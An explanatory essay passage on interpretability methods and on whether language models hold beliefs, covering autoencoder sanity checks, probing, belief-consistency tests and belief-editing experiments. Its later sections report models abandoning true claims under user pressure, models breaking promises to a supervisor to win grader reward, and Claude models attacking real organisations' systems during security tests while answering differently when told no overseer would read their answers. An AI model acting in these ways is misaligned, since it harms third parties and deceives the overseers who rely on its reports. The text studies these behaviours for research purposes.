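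Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations (3, 4) as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, so the activations alone don't determine which one it uses. It will use the third direction because researchers designed it to use few directions at a time, on the assumption that networks store many concepts as directions and use only a few at once.

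To name a feature, a language model reads passages where the feature is most active and writes a short label. A language model then uses only the label to predict where the feature is active in other passages. In the version described next, some words in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the feature is active on those words. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is what guessing would achieve and 1 is perfect.

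### Labels for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that a word's input was different each time it appeared.

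In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. (In the smallest models the random networks did noticeably worse.) Heap and colleagues also published some features picked at random. These six come from layer 16 of the largest model:

| Network | Label, shortened | Score | Spread over different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Numbers used as identifiers in formal documents | 0.957 | 0.414 |
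| Trained | Words related to death and mourning | 0.867 | 0.544 |
| Random | The word "record" | 0.969 | 0.001 |
| Random | Various nouns, often from medicine or commerce | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Control | Function words, punctuation, starts of clauses | 0.472 | 0.583 |
| Control | Nouns or common function words | 0.485 | 0.549 |

A token is a word or a piece of one. The last column is close to zero when a feature is active on a single token, and higher when its activity is spread over many. A feature from a random network has the highest score in the table. The other random-network feature scored poorly because the labelling model missed that every example contained the word "blind".

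Heap and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for why a random network has features that people can name. The first is that the features come from the network's input. A network first turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. Random weights scramble the list for "record", but in much the same way each time, so the autoencoder can still pick it out. The control has no such regularity to preserve. The second explanation is that random networks may amplify sparse structure already in the text. Small-scale experiments gave some support to both explanations but did not distinguish between them.

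The label "record" is therefore accurate, but it doesn't show that the network had learned a concept. Labels can also add meaning that isn't there. In a network with entirely random weights, one feature was active on the word "Christian", and its label mentioned religion. But the examples included Hans Christian Andersen as well as Christian leaders, so the feature was responding to a string of letters.

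The trained and random networks did differ in a way that the average scores did not show. In trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, and some were active on many different tokens yet still fitted their labels. In random networks, the more tokens a feature covered, the worse its label tended to fit. The trained feature for numbers in the table reflects learning, because its examples include house numbers in Austrian, Swiss, Italian and German addresses, which a network can tell from other numbers only by using the surrounding words. Its label, "Numbers used as identifiers", scored 0.957 but seems too broad. So a high score does not always answer the content objection, even when the feature is real.

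Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders, like the Othello probes, extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each direction had to stay within about 37° of a random starting direction. Its labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. On a test of editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French, it scored 0.73 and the ordinary autoencoder 0.72. However, the autoencoder can still learn a good deal within the 37° limit. When the directions were fixed at random, the editing score fell to about 0.6, which is still high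 for untrained features.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic of two set-ups, three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of these directions, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. So accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

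### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals predicted what was in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. If an analysis tests 10,000 spots and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will look significant even with no real signal.

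*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and a worse one. In its first example, a simple probe was trained on the activations of BERT, a language model, after all of BERT's weights had been randomised. The probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. Presumably it learned which activations go with words that are common in bad reviews, in which case the link to sentiment came from training the probe and not from BERT.

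The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many null models and count how many do at least as well as the real network:

p = (1 + number of null models that do at least as well) / (1 + number of null models)

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is too high by the usual standard of 0.05. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the test could distinguish trained from random only in the middle layers.

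*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a failed test doesn't show that the information is missing. Much of what a probe needs to identify nouns is already in the embeddings and survives random layers. The choice of null model also matters. In a small Pythia model, a probe could account for about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude from the embeddings of their names alone, and about 38% after those embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained network's final layers did better than the random ones, so training had added something, but comparing them only with guessing would have overstated how much, because some of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

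### When several explanations fit

The salmon's apparent brain activity was a statistical error that a standard correction removes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes such errors from cases in which several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. More data of the same kind doesn't help choose between the explanations, because they all fit the new data too.

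Intervening on the network to test what causes what doesn't always solve this, because networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour alone. In the paper's small example, an input of 0 or 1 is copied to two parts, A and B, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. One researcher switches off B, finds that the output is still always right, and concludes that A produces the output. Another switches off A and concludes that B does. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because "only A matters" and "only B matters" are equally simple.

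A different intervention settles it. The researchers can set the input to 0 and force one part to 1:

| Explanation | Output if A is forced to 1 | Output if B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | 1 | 1 |

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, because a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts. An important part may seem unused because other parts compensate when it is switched off. Some causal methods let researchers search for a translation between the network's activations and the steps of a proposed algorithm. If the method allows a complicated enough translation, even a random network appears to follow the algorithm.

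Null models cannot fix this or show that a label is right. "Only A matters" would easily beat a random network and still be wrong. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object in the activations of an image classifier. For horses, they trained a second probe to detect pictures without horses that the first probe had wrongly flagged, then tested it on pictures of real horses. Across all 148 objects, the second probes were right 74% of the time, against 81% for the original probes, although they had never been trained on an example of the object. So a probe labelled "horse" may largely be detecting things that tend to accompany horses or look like them. A comparison with random networks would not reveal this, because the trained network may well have learned those things too.

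If autoencoders recovered a network's own concepts, we might expect probes built from their features to need fewer examples or be less affected by mislabelled ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found no consistent advantage over simple probes. They note the underlying difficulty that nobody has a list of a language model's concepts to check the features against.

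### Concepts that people lack

In the 2023 talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that machines and humans share only some of their concepts. Kim argued that researchers, Kim included, had worked as if machines had no concepts that humans lack, because human concepts were the only ones the researchers had. Many of them explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a decision. In 2018 Kim and colleagues found that the maps looked virtually the same after they randomised a network's weights.

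That result shows that the maps were bad explanations, but not that the network's concepts were foreign to us. Kim's work on chess is better evidence for foreign concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Kim and colleagues looked for directions in its activations that were stronger in the lines of play it chose than in those it rejected. They kept only those they could teach to another program and that were easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. They then showed four leading grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four did better on new positions afterwards. In one example, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, with no immediate gain, to dominate the board later.

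Some of the improvement could have come from practice. Still, the grandmasters could make sense of at least some of the ideas, which suggests that people can learn some concepts they don't already have.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend inventing words for machine concepts. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would mark the word "sentiment" with an M as a reminder that the network's category probably differs from ours. McDermott's "G0034" served much the same purpose. Hewitt and colleagues expect human and machine concepts to differ more as machines surpass people, rather than become more alike as models grow.

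Their argument doesn't fully support their title. They accept that any concept might be describable at length in existing words, and object mainly that the description would be cumbersome. "House numbers in continental European addresses" is cumbersome, but it is ordinary English and probably describes the trained feature better than the automatic label did.

### Features that predict and control behaviour

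The strongest reply to these doubts is that some features do more than fit a plausible label. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) investigates why models trained on bad answers in one narrow subject start to behave badly in others. For example, after OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

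Wang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after such training. They then added each feature's direction to the model's activations, as in the Othello edits. The feature they called "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the badly trained versions give fewer. Its activity also distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before their answers in tests revealed a problem.

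Picking the best of 1,000 features can produce a match by chance, as in the salmon study, but a chance match would be unlikely to work in both directions and across several separately trained models, as this feature did. Researchers also did not have to propose the category beforehand, as they do with a probe. Wang and colleagues observe that people would describe the training in words such as "insecure code" and the result in quite different words, such as "evil". That supports Kim's warning about relying on familiar descriptions, although Wang and colleagues' own description is in plain English.

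Successful steering doesn't show that "toxic persona" is the right name for the feature. "Villain in a story" or "advice that a decent person would not give" might predict the same effects, as both sets of labels did for the Othello network. Researchers could compare how active the feature is when a rude character gives sound advice and when a polite one gives dangerous advice.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started from human words instead. Anthropic explains that they asked its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the activation pattern for each emotion. Across a large and varied set of documents, the patterns were strongest on passages about the matching emotion. The Decoder reports that in a programming task the model could not complete honestly,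 the "desperate" pattern grew steadily stronger as attempts failed, and pushed the model towards shortcuts.

The pattern is therefore informative about behaviour in situations very unlike the stories it came from. But a search that begins with 171 emotion words can't find a state that none of them fits. We would also expect the pattern to grow as failures mount whether it stood for "desperate" or "has failed several times". If it grew just as much when the model had been told that failure didn't matter, "has failed several times" would be the better description.

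## Whether language models hold beliefs

A feature shows at most that a concept is active. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are active together, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", as Chalmers points out, and either could be a goal, a prediction or a supposition. Anyone who says that a language model believes something needs to identify a complete proposition and give a reason to think the model treats it as true.

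### What philosophers have proposed

In 2022 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued against describing language models as knowing or believing things. When a model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan holds that we have really asked it which words are likely to come next in text written by people. This is a form of the redundancy objection. Its weakness is that "predicting words" describes the model's task but not how the model performs it. The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, but it formed an internal representation of the board and used it to make those predictions.

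Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite position in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from a model's observable behavior, such as answering questions. They argue that answering a question normally implies knowing the answer, and that knowing implies believing. The step from answering to knowing is the doubtful one, because a lucky guess is also an answer.

Interpretationists judge an ascription of belief by how well it predicts behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. This view is close to Dennett's intentional stance. It allows experiments to address whether language models hold beliefs, although someone still has to decide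 what "sufficiently well" means.

Chalmers would rather identify a system's beliefs from its internal states. His goal is "thought logging", which means keeping a running list of the system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a judgment, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. To decide what an internal state is about, Chalmers would consider both what it carries information about and what the system uses it for. The list could never be complete, because a system that believes one claim arguably also believes every statement of the form "this claim or that one", so a log would have to be limited to active or important judgments.

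Chalmers also thinks there are several notions close to belief, and that disputes over which one is real belief are partly verbal. That seems right, but the four positions differ over which experiments matter. Cappelen and Dever already count an ordinary conversation as good evidence. An interpretationist needs predictions, and thought logging needs a method for distinguishing a model's beliefs from everything else in its activations.

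### A search for truth without labels

One such method, contrast-consistent search, attracted a lot of interest in 2022. An ordinary probe learns from labels that people supply, so it can at best find what people already think is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the new method, which was meant to find what a model takes to be true without giving the probe any answers.

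It starts from pairs of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one text in each pair is true. The researchers run the model on both and save its activations. They then subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts and the average for all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe turns each text's activations into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

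loss = (p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

Here p₁ is the probe's number for the "Yes" text and p₂ its number for the "No" text. The first term is small when the two add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term is small when the probe commits itself to one of them:

| p₁ | p₂ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
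| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The model seemed to have known correct answers that it didn't give, and the probe seemed to have detected that knowledge.

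The argument depended on few other features behaving as truth does. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can do so. Take a probe that ignores truth and registers only whether the question mentions an animal. If it does, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text, and if it doesn't, the reverse:

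| Question | Truth probe ("Yes", "No") | Animal probe ("Yes", "No") |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on every question, because in each row the two numbers add up to 1 and one of them is 0. The loss requires only that the probe's answer flips between a statement and its negation, so it cannot distinguish the probe for truth from the probe for animals.

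The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might still find the truth if truth stands out more than anything else in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether an irrelevant feature could interfere. They used film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end, the probe did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and in many runs it sorted the texts perfectly by the added word.

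In the next experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character, Alice. The probe now found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Exactly one of "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative" agrees with Alice, so agreement with her flips between the two statements just as truth does. The information about the review was still there, but less prominent.

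This result is a little less damning than it sounds, because the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. A model predicting what the next speaker will think should therefore predict agreement with her, so the probe may have found the next speaker's belief. That would not fix the method, since nobody could have told from the probe whose belief it was. In a subtler version, where the prompt only described Alice's general attitude, almost half the probes found her opinion on the relevant texts and most of the others didn't, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

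Farquhar and colleagues also found that a standard statistical technique that makes no use of consistency gave much the same answers. Researchers have since relied more on combining different kinds of evidence. Some train probes on labeled examples and check them by changing the activations, as with Othello. Chalmers describes probes by Feng and colleagues that find a name and a country in the activations, detect whether the model has linked them, and output a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders, which generate a paragraph describing a set of activations but can include false details. Other researchers ignore the activations and test whether a model's answers are coherent with one another.

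### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder took this last approach. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model saw a patient's details but not whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and had to judge which of two conditions produced the higher average.

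For each case they asked 16 questions. Three asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice of range. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve were decisions with stated conditions, in matched sets of three:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.
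- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as costly as a false alarm.

Saying yes to all three when the probability is above 20%, and no when it is below, gives the best average result. The other sets used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number for each case, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. In the version of their equation that uses the stated thresholds, the relation can be written like this:

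odds of saying yes = c × (odds of the belief / odds of the threshold)ᵝ

The constants c and β describe how the language model makes decisions and are the same for every case. Suppose c is 1, β is 4, and the model's degree of belief that a patient is ill is 30%. The model should answer yes about 90% of the time when the threshold is 20%, but about 35% of the time when the threshold is 33.3%. A larger β makes the switch from no to yes sharper.

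To test this, they estimated the constants from some of the cases. For each new patient, they inferred the hidden number from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models.

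The gap between strong and weak models was wider in harder tests. Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two of the three ways of posing a decision and predicted the third, and did the same with the three areas. The predictions remained good for the strongest models but got noticeably worse for the weak ones. Weak models also tended to need a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. For the best models, answers to the question "how probable is it?" captured over 90% of what all the other answers revealed.

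### Why the restrictions matter

A single number can encode any amount of information. An observer could write a model's decisions about a patient as a string of digits, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and call the resulting number, 0.1011…, the model's belief. Each decision would then "follow" from the belief, because the observer would read off the right digit. Requiring the number to predict answers that the observer hasn't yet seen rules out the crudest form of this method, but a number could still encode several unrelated patterns of behaviour.

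Smolin and Wilder therefore require a higher number to make yes more likely on every question. This excludes combinations such as the following:

| | Screen if at least 5% likely | Screen if at least 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Yes | No |
| Patient B | No | Yes |

Whichever of A and B has the higher number should be more likely to get a yes in both columns. The equation can treat a few pairs that break this pattern as noise, but if a model produced them regularly, no single number would predict it well. Using two hidden numbers or more flexible curves in the equation did not noticeably improve the predictions.

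The triviality objection still has some force. A medical risk calculator with a cut-off would pass the basic test perfectly, since one number determines everything it recommends. But the calculator could not read a bet or switch to Werewolf, and several language models that could do both gave much less coherent answers. So the test does distinguish between systems that might seem alike after a short chat with each.

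Smolin and Wilder establish a pattern in the model's behaviour. The model receives all the details of the case with every question and reasons before it answers, so it may work out the odds afresh each time. This isn't a problem for an interpretationist or a dispositionalist, but a representationalist will want to know what in the network functions as the hidden number, which Smolin and Wilder leave open. It is also somewhat unclear what the belief would be about, because a number for "this patient looks unwell" would often predict the same decisions as a number for kidney disease. Including patients with other serious illnesses would help to distinguish the two.

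### Agreeing that the Earth is flat

People who believe that the Earth is round don't usually stop believing it because a friend asks them to. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) examined whether language models also hold on to such claims under pressure. They chose five that seem hard to give up, including that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Moon landings happened. A user asserted the opposite and kept up the pressure for 20 turns without offering any evidence on the subject. The user sometimes appealed to friendship and trust, and sometimes argued that a model can't be sure of anything because its convictions are only statistics from its training data.

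The eight models available in October 2025 and the eight successors available in February 2026 all gave way at some point. One of DeepSeek's models agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable. OpenAI's GPT-4o went on to describe how horizons and sunsets work on a flat Earth. Some of the newer models resisted the appeals to friendship but gave way to the sceptical arguments. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat the claims they gave up as core beliefs, which a believer keeps even when unable to answer the argument against them.

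The standard for giving way was lenient, though. A model had to do so in only one of five runs, and openly suspending judgment counted as much as endorsing the false claim. A philosophy student who suspends judgment about the shape of the Earth after an hour of sceptical argument would also meet that standard, yet would still book flights assuming it is round. Sokol and colleagues did not test people with the same 20 turns, and they acknowledge that a model may only have been accommodating the user.

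We could test whether a model has adopted a claim or only agreed with it by giving it a task that depends on the claim. For example, we could ask a model that has just agreed that the Earth is flat to plan a flight from Chile to Australia. If it routes the plane across the South Pacific, only its statements have changed. A route over North America, as a common flat-Earth map would suggest, would show that the change also affected its planning.

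These results are compatible with those of Smolin and Wilder, who asked each question separately and without pressuring the model. A model can answer coherently about a patient and still abandon its answer after a long argument. But the results do count against the claim that we can learn what a model believes just by asking it, since its answers depend so much on what came earlier in the conversation.

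### The model, the character or the conversation

In the Alice case, the probe found a belief, but nobody could say whose it was. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows. A belief might also belong to a single conversation, since one network takes part in many conversations at once and each may lead to different conclusions.

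Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probabilities depend on the conversation. They had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which round came before. Answers from a different conversation about the same case helped predict what a model would decide, but answers from the same conversation usually helped more.

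On this evidence, some of the belief belongs to the model and some to the conversation. This fits reasonably well with Chalmers's distinction between standing beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, and active judgments, which would appear in its activations. A person may also reach different conclusions from the same evidence on different days, but only one at a time. The question "What does the model believe about this patient?" may have several correct answers at once, because the model can be in several conversations.

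The evidence about characters is harder to interpret. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models psychological surveys designed for people, sometimes after assigning a one-sentence identity such as "You are a philosopher." These identities made little difference on a survey about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, but made more on a longer survey about human nature, morality and knowledge. The largest shifts on that survey came from the identity of an accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

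Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model has a worldview that underlies any character it plays. But when they compared one model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the assistant rated the world as markedly less good, safe and alive. We could equally describe this change as one character replacing another. They define belief by whether it helps to explain and predict behaviour, and by that definition a survey answer is only initial evidence of a belief. The evidence would be stronger if a model that rates the world as dangerous also gave more cautious advice.

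### Changing a belief and watching what follows

If a belief guides behaviour, changing the belief should change the behaviour in a predictable way. Chalmers describes an early attempt to do this, in which researchers altered one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the change had spread beyond a single sentence. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe the tower was in Rome would give both answers, so the researchers seem to have changed something narrower than a belief.

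Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. They did this to test whether a model does what its developers want or what it thinks the grader rewards. Normally these are the same, so a model's behaviour doesn't show which one it is following.

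They therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. The documents described each party's preferences but not how models behave, so the copies had no described behaviour to imitate. The preferences were not stated in the prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model might treat them as false or recognise a test.

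The copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table gives the share of runs in which they broke it, for versions of OpenAI's o3 from an earlier and a later stage of a training run that included no safety training:

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
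| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Word association alone would not explain the gap, because each set of documents discusses both honesty and finishing the task. In a check on the method that strengthens the case, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then gave all three versions documents about which style of Python code each party prefers. Each version adopted the style preferred by the party it had learned to please, so the same new information led to different behaviour depending on the model's aim, as it should if beliefs and desires combine to guide behaviour. The experiment changed beliefs and kept aims fixed, the reverse of the devaluation test on rats.

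In their first attempts, which failed, the documents described only one party's preference. One version of the model, which had learned to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. This spoiled the measurement, but we expect believers to draw new conclusions from new beliefs, and we never see a thermostat do so. Højmark and colleagues caution that the model's behavior may partly be a side effect of the training, in which one party's preference affects how the model represents another's.

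The method also assumes that the model sorts the parties as the documents do. Højmark and colleagues argue that any capable model has strong reason to distinguish its user, its developer and its grader. This is plausible, and the three trained versions support it, but sorting discs into black and white must have seemed just as natural to the first people who looked inside the Othello network. A model that believes "the grader rewards honesty" would behave much the same in the promise task as one that believes "honesty gets good results in tasks like this". Documents that set the two beliefs against each other could show which better describes the model.

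### What Claude took to be real

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions had wrongly described the tests as simulations with no internet access. Anthropic first said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and regretted making strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

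The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated in its written reasoning. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the story. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly treated only about 1% that way. So the model could recognise signs of a real system when it saw them in isolation, but during the incident it mostly explained them away or ignored them.

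Anthropic also paused the record of the incident at many points and inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. Later the figure fell close to zero for long stretches. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, rather than 13%, when Anthropic promised that nobody overseeing the test would read the answer. Asking is therefore a poor way to find out what the model took to be real, because the answer depends on when and how someone asks.

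The most informative evidence came from replaying parts of the incident with edits. At one point, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model reasoned that it was real or might be from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model continued stayed at about 45%. If believing it was in a simulation had allowed the model to continue, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often. Only a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet kept the model from continuing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

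This counts against the July explanation, but it doesn't show that the model secretly believed the target was real. Thinking that the target might be real is much weaker than believing that it is. A model could have had a moderate degree of belief and gone ahead anyway because its threshold for stopping was very high, as Smolin and Wilder's equation would allow. Anthropic's own diagnosis includes both biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness about the possible harm.

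In 44 of 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in English, produced descriptions suggesting that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the descriptions can be invented. The English wording may also add a distinction between real and simulated that the activations do not contain, as in "the wallet is real".

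A second model, which Anthropic uses internally for research, behaved differently. It backed off in every replay when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the environment was real, and in none when the sentence stated that the environment was simulated. Its reading of the evidence was also biased, but its actions depended heavily on whether it took the environment to be real. "It attacked because it believed this was a simulation" therefore explains this model's behavior better than that of Mythos 5, although both produced reasoning that described a simulation.

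### How the introduction changes the ascription

The people who make these ascriptions are also easy to influence. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI into four groups. Three groups watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, corresponding to Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. The fourth group watched no video. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

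The companion group gave an average rating of 2.76, and the others 2.40. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers had inferred more than the video said. A second study of 604 people nine months later found the same effect. As with the cartoon blob, all the groups were rating the same thing. The effect is modest, and it doesn't show which group's ratings were more accurate.

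The ratings also put knowledge and belief in different groups. "Knowing things" was grouped with reasoning and remembering, and participants rated the capacities in that group at 4.6 on average. "Holding beliefs" was grouped with free will and self-awareness, where the average was 1.75. These averages cover many capacities, so they don't show exactly how people rated those two. Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it, so if many people readily credit a language model with knowledge but hesitate over belief, they may mean little more by "knows" than that the model can supply the right answer.
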